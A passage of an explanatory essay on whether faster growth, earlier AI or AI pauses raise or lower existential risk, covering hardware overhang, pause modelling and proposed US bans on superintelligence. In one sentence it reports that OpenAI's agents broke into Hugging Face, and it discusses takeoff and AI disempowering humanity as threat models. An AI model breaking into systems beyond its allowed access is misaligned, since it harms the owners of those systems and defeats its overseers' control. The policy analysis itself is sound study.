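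The example assumes that technology improves 2% a year and that the yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.1% today. The risk then peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is about 65%. A sudden jump that put the world ten years ahead would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. This is a modest gain from so much growth, though it would be enormous to anyone who counts all future generations.

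After the peak, the risk falls slowly, in the long run by about 0.4% a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve. Over nine tenths of the remaining danger in the example comes after the peak, much of it centuries from now. That makes the example a poor guide to AI. In the discussion of the 2019 draft, a reader noted that faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. Another agreed that if AI arrived within 50 to 100 years and decided whether humanity survives, the later benefits of faster growth would never come.

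### When safety depends on time

The forum post *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that the argument for faster growth fails if the peak in risk is high enough, as it might be with AI. But in the simplest version of the model, if the world has to cross the peak, crossing it quickly is better however high it is. Delay makes sense if people can lower the peak while they wait.

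Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which slower growth makes the future safer. Safety measures improve over time regardless of economic growth, and by year 99 they have made any given technology 10,000 times safer. In a slow-growing world, technology has become 10 times more dangerous by then, so the overall risk has fallen a thousandfold. In a fast-growing world, technology has become 1,000 times more dangerous, so the risk has fallen only tenfold. If both trends continue, the slow world has a chance of lasting forever and the fast one has none.

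Whether faster growth makes the future safer depends on where safety comes from, which is also the issue with Wei Dai's numbers. It does if safety comes from wealth and technology, as better vaccines do. It makes the future more dangerous if safety comes from things that take years however rich people are, such as building trust between governments or finding insights that each build on the last.

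### Who decides how much to spend on safety

The models also assume that society chooses wisely. Shulman objected that this assumes away nearly all of the problem. A world that made collective decisions about risk would have no nuclear weapons and would have prepared for COVID-19 after the SARS outbreak. But each country gets only a small part of the benefit from making the world safer. If a measure costs $10 billion and prevents $100 billion of harm spread evenly over the world, a country with a twentieth of the world's people gains $5 billion and has no selfish reason to pay for it. Getting richer doesn't end an arms race, because a rich country can fear conquest as much as a poor one.

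Suppose, as a rough test, that decision-makers in the example count only a twentieth of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe, and nothing else changes. Safety spending then starts about a century later, the yearly risk climbs above 1%, and the chance of survival falls from 65% to a few percent. Faster growth would still help a little, because even selfish countries spend more on safety as they get richer. Shulman's objection therefore weakens the model's optimistic estimate of survival more than its conclusion that faster growth is safer, unless growth also intensifies the arms race.

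Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that sufficiently severe and lasting policy failures could reverse their result. They also say their paper is not an argument against regulation. In their model, much of the benefit of growth comes from strict regulation being adopted sooner.

### When progress itself is the danger

Thorstad raised a different problem with the 2020 version, its assumption that risk comes from producing consumer goods. According to the forum post *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he considered Aschenbrenner's model the best argument that the present danger is temporary, but thought the worst risks more plausibly came from advancing technology. The 2024 version makes risk depend directly on technology and also covers step risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk.

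Suppose the world will run 100 dangerous experiments, each with a 0.1% chance of disaster. The total risk is about 9.5% whether it runs one a year for a century or ten a year for a decade. If rushing doubles the risk of each experiment, because laboratories have less time to learn from the last one, the total over the fast decade rises to 18%. Bostrom has compared invention to drawing balls from an urn in which a few balls are deadly. Drawing faster brings out the deadly balls sooner but doesn't add any.

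With the best possible policy, speed can reduce even this kind of risk. Running several dangerous experiments at once gives a stronger reason to take precautions than running one, and some precautions cover them all at no extra cost. For example, testing sewage for new diseases costs the same whether it protects against accidents at one laboratory or ten. But each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that precautions can be shared less than their model assumes.

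The economist Chad Jones has built two models, published in 2016 and 2024, in which the speed of progress makes no direct difference to risk. Each advance carries the same risk however quickly it comes, as in Russian roulette, so people have to decide how far to go. The newsletter essay *AI acceleration* summarizes the 2024 model, which is about AI. Jones finds that people who care a lot about risk should be very cautious about pursuing AI only for economic growth, and that even infinite wealth might not justify a chance of extinction.

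The reason is that wellbeing has a ceiling when γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that a year of life is currently worth about four times what a person consumes in a year. On that assumption and with their measure of wellbeing, the largest one-off risk of death that a person should accept in return for unlimited wealth is

1 / (1 + 4(γ − 1))

The acceptable risk is a third if γ is 1.5, a fifth if it is 2 and a ninth if it is 3. No real technology offers unlimited wealth, so the acceptable risk would be lower in practice.

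Jones makes an exception for AI that helps people live longer, because the added years directly offset the risk of death. If AI also doubled people's remaining years, the acceptable risk at a γ of 2 would rise from 20% to 60%, provided they valued later years as much as earlier ones. This calculation includes only the present generation. Later generations could still become rich and long-lived if the present one waited, so anyone who counts them should accept far less risk.

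### The safest rate of growth

In the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) examine which growth rate minimizes total risk and conclude that it is typically above zero and could easily be high. A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog post, explains why there can be an upper limit. Faster growth shortens exposure to existing dangers, but it adds to the danger of progress if the danger of experimenting rises more than in proportion to its pace. Zero is never the best rate as long as the present world carries some risk.

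Suppose the world will become safe once it has made as much progress as 100 years at today's pace would bring. Until then, it faces a background risk of catastrophe of 0.1% a year, plus a yearly risk from progress that quadruples when the pace doubles. Slower growth would then reduce the yearly risk from progress but prolong the world's exposure to the background risk.

| Pace of progress | Total risk if progress now adds 0.1% a year | Total risk if progress now adds 0.025% a year |
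|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 22.1% | 19.1% |
| Today's | 18.1% | 11.8% |
| Twice today's | 22.1% | 9.5% |
| Four times today's | 34.6% | 11.8% |

The safest pace is today's in the middle column and twice today's in the right-hand column. Nobody can measure the risk from progress accurately enough to know which column is closer to the truth. 2PM nevertheless tells executives that risk is "outrun", which ignores the bottom row. An intelligence explosion would be far below that row, so evidence that 3% growth is safer than 1% would not show that an explosion is safe.

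In all of these models, everything speeds up or slows down at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that encouraging vaccine research while discouraging work that makes diseases easier to engineer may well reduce pandemic risk more than any change in the overall pace of progress. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) similarly suggests that, if AI is about to transform the world, even a few years in which protective technologies get ahead of dangerous ones could be quite valuable.

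## Whether to slow hardware or build AI while hardware is scarce

Computing hardware is an obvious candidate for anyone who would rather slow particular technologies than progress as a whole, because more hardware lets people build powerful AI with less understanding of how it works. Bostrom opposed faster hardware in *Superintelligence* (2014). But some people who share his worry about overhangs argue that if hardware is going to improve anyway, developers should build AI early, before much spare hardware exists.

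### Bostrom's verdict on hardware

*Superintelligence 27* summarises Bostrom's complaints about faster hardware. It brings AI sooner, which leaves less time to prepare. It also lets developers rely on brute force, so they need less understanding of what they are building. A bigger hardware overhang makes the transition faster and makes it harder to limit how much hardware an AI can reach. Faster hardware also gives small, less careful projects a better chance.

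He also saw some benefits, including a better chance of a singleton instead of several competing powers. Better computers had also made the internet possible, and with it much of the research on AI risk. But he thought existing computers were already good enough for most such research.

On balance, he judged faster hardware to be bad from an "impersonal" perspective, one that doesn't favour people who are already alive. Those who care only about present people have more reason to want faster hardware, because advanced technology might save those people from dying in the next century.

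The complaint about brute force has held up well, since developers have made much of their recent progress by training larger models on more compute. The complaint about small projects has not held up at the frontier, where the leading companies' budgets have grown much faster than chip prices have fallen.

*Superintelligence 27* also reports two objections from Kenzi Amodei. One concerns the Great Filter, the obstacle that usually stops a planet from producing a civilisation that spreads visibly through space. Astronomers can detect about 10<sup>22</sup> stars but have seen no sign of another civilisation, so such an obstacle must exist, and it could still lie ahead of humanity. A runaway AI is a poor candidate, because an AI that spread through space would be just as visible as the civilisation it replaced. Other dangers would then deserve more concern, state risk would be higher than Bostrom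 assumed, and waiting would be more dangerous.

This objection is fairly weak. The obstacle may lie in the distant past, for example at the origin of life, and an AI could destroy a civilisation without leaving its planet. The known dangers that might come before AI also don't look deadly enough to stop nearly every civilisation.

Her other objection was that people in the 1960s probably thought they had plenty of computing power too. If a trend keeps bringing benefits that nobody predicted, it is hard to say when it will stop doing so. That is a good reason to doubt Bostrom's claim that existing computers are good enough. But a catastrophe would permanently rule out the unknown benefits that slower hardware progress would only delay.

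### Altman's case for an early start

In OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), chief executive Sam Altman favored a gradual transition that would give people and institutions time to understand AI and regulate it. The forum post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes him describing an early arrival of AGI followed by a slow takeoff as the safest combination. He thought an early arrival would make coordination easier and would probably slow the takeoff, because there would be "less of a compute overhang".

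The part about hardware has four premises:

1. Hardware will keep growing whether or not people build AI.
2. Building AI now uses up hardware that would otherwise be spare.
3. The less spare hardware there is, the more gradual the transition.
4. A more gradual transition is worth more than the preparation time that an early start gives up.

### Who pays for the chips

For decades, hardware improved without much spending on AI, because gamers, scientists and phone makers paid for better processors. Shulman and Sandberg could reasonably take this progress for granted in 2010.

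It is much harder to take for granted now. Recent growth in AI compute has come more from higher spending than from better chips, and companies spent the money because they had AI to train and sell. If, without an AI industry, the computing power a dollar buys had doubled every two and a half years, a fixed budget would buy 256 times as much after 20 years. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown 3.3-fold a year, a rate that would multiply it by 256 in less than five years.

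Starting early therefore creates much of the hardware it is supposed to use up. Altman's critics also accused him of adding to the problem deliberately. By early 2024 he was trying to raise money for chip manufacturing, with sums as high as $7 trillion under discussion. A commenter on the forum post asked why anyone worried about an overhang would speed up chip production, and suspected that the argument was a justification for what Altman already wanted to do. In *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the argument an excuse and say his own building plans showed it was hollow. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* compared the 2023 statement to an imaginary one in which ExxonMobil promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat.

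Extra chip factories would increase the number of copies of a much better model that could run when it appeared, even though AI companies put new chips to work as soon as they arrive. Chips that are busy with today's models can switch to a better one almost immediately, and a factory that outlasts the plan will make whatever sells. In the chip plans' defence, using new chips as they arrive would let developers see how each larger cluster's models behaved before building the next. Altman's conduct shows that companies may not act on the argument for building AI while hardware is scarce when that would mean buying fewer chips, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

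### What remains after the hardware is in use

One reader of Altman's statement was puzzled by its logic, because if AI arrives soon, companies will still have plenty of room to scale up, so the overhang should be large. Another reader suggested that Altman was comparing an early start with a delay of ten years or so, after which the same AI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. An early start leaves less spare hardware than such a delay would, but it could still leave a lot.

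Training a model also occupies hardware only temporarily. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that when training ends, the same hardware can run copies of the model. Karnofsky's estimate of 300 million copies relies on this freed hardware, so it doesn't require any to be spare beforehand.

The forum post *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* models an AI's capability as a function of spending, hardware efficiency and software efficiency. In this model, a rapid takeoff begins when their combined effect reaches a fixed level, so a developer with more of one needs less of the others to reach it.

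Suppose the level is 10<sup>30</sup> units of effective compute. A patient developer reaches it with 10<sup>26</sup> operations and software 10,000 times as efficient as today's. A hurried developer spends more on hardware and reaches it earlier, with 10<sup>28</sup> operations and software only 100 times as efficient as today's. The hurried developer's AIs then have a hundred times more software improvement left to find, and they can improve software faster than anything else. They also have a bigger computer. The post assumes that a hundred times more training compute goes into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much data, and that the same computer can afterwards run ten times as many copies.

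In the post's main comparison, the takeoff's top speed rises from 24 to 52 factors of ten a year if the industry uses up its room for higher spending three times as fast before the takeoff. These numbers are illustrative, since some inputs are arbitrary, but the direction is plausible. Spending more to start early could make the transition more sudden, the opposite of what Altman wanted. If spending was going to reach its maximum before the takeoff anyway, raising it earlier doesn't change the top speed and gives people longer to study capable models.

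A commenter thought the model undervalues early spending because it treats the room for higher spending as fixed. That room depends on what share of the world's AI chips the largest training run uses, and the number of chips keeps growing. Using a large share while the total is small leaves less room for a sudden jump later.

In the model, better software before the takeoff makes the takeoff slower, provided it doesn't increase the number of copies that can run after training. The post therefore favours methods that get more out of existing models but are expensive to run. On this view, it would be safer to have ten very expensive AI researchers in 2029 than 10,000 cheap ones in 2030.

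Even without an overhang, the transition could still be sudden if AI crossed an unseen threshold or rapidly improved its own software.

### Time now and time later

*Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* tries to present the strongest version of OpenAI's case, which its writers don't fully accept. They agree that it would be better still if AGI arrived late and the takeoff were equally slow. The argument for starting early is that it makes a slow takeoff more likely, and that a month during the takeoff is more useful than a month before it. During the takeoff, safety researchers can experiment on powerful systems and use each generation to help check the next. Governments usually regulate in response to something they can see, and the public learns to live with AI by using it.

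The post also argued that coordination was easier early on. In 2023 the few leading laboratories were all Western, and most took the risks seriously. That advantage had shrunk by December 2026, when the best Chinese open model was only about three months behind the best public closed models. However, several Western companies backed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026.

One commenter objected that nobody can choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology, and that companies can choose only whether to hurry. The commenter imagined two equally likely worlds. In one, AI is very hard to make safe and takes off fast, and humanity's chance of survival is 0% if companies hurry and 1% if they don't. In the other, the problem is easier and overhangs matter a lot, and hurrying raises the chance from 5% to 50%. On average, hurrying gives a 25% chance of survival and not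 hurrying gives 3%. Nearly all of the difference comes from the guess that hurrying makes survival ten times as likely in the second world. If hurrying raised the chance there only from 5% to 6%, both policies would average 3%.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject hurrying altogether and call it suicidal. They say that developers grow AIs instead of crafting them, and that nobody is close to knowing how to grow one that reliably cares about what its designers want. Growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem. Soares has also argued that alignment research has steps that must be done in order, so months of frantic work during the takeoff may not be able to replace years of work before it.

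The dispute is partly about how much researchers can learn from weaker systems. OpenAI got useful evidence from its agents in May 2026, well before they broke into Hugging Face, but did not make good use of it. A month during the takeoff is more useful than an earlier one only if developers act on what they see.

### How much progress a pause would store up

The overhang argument is also a common objection to pausing AI. Suppose governments stopped AI training and research for five years while chips kept improving. If performance per dollar rose 1.4-fold a year, a developer could buy about 5.4 times as much compute for the same money after the pause (1.4<sup>5</sup> ≈ 5.4). Training compute has recently grown four- to fivefold a year, so this is only about one year's growth.

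Newer figures raise the estimate slightly. If cost-effectiveness improves by 49% a year, chips would become 7.3 times as cost-effective over the five years. With training compute growing fivefold a year, that gain equals about 15 months of compute growth, or 11 to 19 months across Epoch AI's range for chip improvement.

But AI was also progressing through better software before the pause. On Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold software gain each year, effective compute has been growing about 50-fold a year. The progress that a pause stores up, in years, is

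ln(gain during the pause) / ln(yearly growth before it)

For better chips alone, this is ln 7.3 / ln 50, or about six months. If developers used the whole gain as soon as the pause ended, society would gain 60 months before the takeoff and lose six months later. The pause would be a mistake only if a later month were worth more than ten times as much as an earlier one. The table shows the same calculation for pauses that allow more activities to continue.

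| What continues during a five-year pause | Gain in effective compute | Progress stored up | How many times as valuable later months must be for the pause to be a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips improve, but nobody stockpiles them | 7-fold | 6 months | 10 |
| Chips improve, and companies keep buying them at the same yearly cost | 14-fold | 8 months | 7 |
| The world's stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year | 390-fold | 18 months | 3.3 |
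| Chips improve without stockpiling, and algorithm research continues at full speed | 730,000-fold | 41 months | 1.4 |
| The chip stock and algorithms both keep growing at full speed | 39-million-fold | 54 months | 1.1 |

Stockpiling hardware during a pause adds surprisingly little if spending stays constant. The stockpile becomes a serious problem only if spending keeps rising, which would mean that companies could still make money from existing models or were confident the pause would end. Continued algorithm research matters more, because a pause that stopped only large training runs could, in the worst case, store up nearly all the progress it was meant to prevent.

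The last two rows are probably too pessimistic, because researchers who can't do large training runs would find better algorithms more slowly. The result also depends on how fast software was improving in the first place. If it was improving twofold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the stored progress would be 10, 14, 31, 28 and 49 months, and rising chip purchases would matter slightly more than algorithm research.

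One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* guessed that a six-month pause would leave about three months less time later. Another guessed that alignment research during the takeoff was ten times as valuable as research before it. If both were right, that pause would lose more than it gained. If the second guess were right, even the tightest pause in the table would only break even. Nobody has measured the relative value of the two kinds of time, and people who believe that alignment needs many steps in sequence would put the ratio much closer to one.

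### Overhangs in other technologies

The table assumes that developers would catch up at once when a pause ended. In 2023 Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for precedents in several hundred graphs of technological progress, taken from a database with 135 entries and 21 of the group's own case studies. Heninger wanted cases where something external, such as a war or a ban, had stopped a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving, and where rapid growth followed.

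The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War moved industry to more important work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft during the war, but private buyers couldn't easily get them until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years, almost returning to the old trend, before stalling again.

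Other candidates fitted less well. The capacity of optical cables stalled and then caught up completely, but the stall had an internal cause: one new generation of cable needed three design changes at once. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that thirteen years of better industrial methods had suddenly made alcohol much cheaper. Heninger found no good price data to check this.

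Heninger suggested several reasons why catch-up is rare. Governments seldom lift a ban completely. In 1974 American scientists stopped all experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and a year later they replaced the ban with strict guidelines. Some of the guidelines have since loosened, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974. A ban also drives away investors and students, and students take longer to come back. And if the banned technology accounted for much of the demand for an input, that input also improves more slowly.

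A comment on the AI Impacts post argued that AI is unusual. Most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, but AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. Heninger's one good example fits this objection, since fast cars were limited by their engines and caught up when they got better ones. But racing cars were a negligible part of the market for jet engines, so stopping them did not slow engine development. AI companies buy most of the world's advanced packaging and fast memory. A pause that ended their demand would slow chip progress considerably, while one that let them keep selling existing models might hardly affect it.

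### Limits on training, chips or research

A limit on training alone is the simplest to enforce at first, because a very large training run needs a very large data centre, but enforcement gets harder every year. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost less than $2 million in ten years, even without better algorithms. Many more people could then break the limit, and whoever did so could quickly go far beyond what law-abiding developers had built.

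OpenAI's 2023 statement suggested that the most advanced AI projects might one day agree to limit the growth of their training compute. If they let it rise 49% a year, in line with better chips, and spending on chips levelled off, much less unused hardware would pile up than under a fixed limit. People who fear such an overhang have little reason to prefer full speed to a rising limit, as long as algorithms don't improve rapidly in the meantime.

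Limiting chips as well would deal with the hardware directly. One commenter on *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* thought chip factories would be much easier to coordinate than software, because a few participants in their fragile international supply chain could slow everyone down. Limiting chips would have a major drawback, since advanced chips have many harmless uses.

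In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a narrower measure in the U.S. Senate, a bill to halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. *Sen. Sanders (I-VT) and Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (D-NY) propose AI data*, a forum post, adds that the bill covers upgrades to existing data centres and restricts exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. The bill would not stop factories in Taiwan from making chips, and companies could store them. But stored chips are useless without a building and electricity, which usually take a year or more to provide. Developers would therefore catch up more slowly after a construction ban than after a training ban, when they could start training the day it ended.

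Neither measure affects algorithms. If hardware did not improve for five years while algorithm research continued at full speed, 35 months of progress could still build up during the pause. This research is the hardest part to limit, because people can do much of it on modest computers and share the results in conversation.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026, would restrict training and some of this research. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would ban such systems permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had working rules. Companies that broke the law could lose the right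 to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary includes export controls and international agreements but no limit on making chips or building data centres at home, so hardware could keep accumulating during the pause unless the March bill also passed.

The bill would ban AI systems that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), this capacity is the first of six "precursor" characteristics, and nobody could develop, own, fund or use a system with any one of them. People could still look for better algorithms without such systems, but the ban would break the feedback loop behind a software intelligence explosion.

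Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports Casar saying that the bill targets this loop, "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build better versions of themselves. Reason objects that the phrase appears only once in the bill and is not defined. It adds that the sponsors say today's models can automate research, so by their account the bill would outlaw AI that is already in use. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, but a ban that spared current systems would do less to limit an overhang. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

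How the pause ends matters as much as what it covers. The Act sets no end date, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that advanced systems would afterwards need federal approval before deployment. An agency could release the progress built up during the pause in steps by approving slightly stronger models every few months, but only for developers under its control. A five-year pause in the United States alone would last about 20 times as long as the three-month lead over the best Chinese open model.

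Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Act is still in committee. It faces a Republican Congress, and the day before its unveiling President Trump told the United Nations, "We will only encourage superintelligence". In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which he thought some Republicans might support. That bill would target the fastest feedback loop without limiting training budgets or chip production. If the backfire model is right, software improvements would go unused while computers grew, and the first developer to break the ban could then apply them on the larger hardware.
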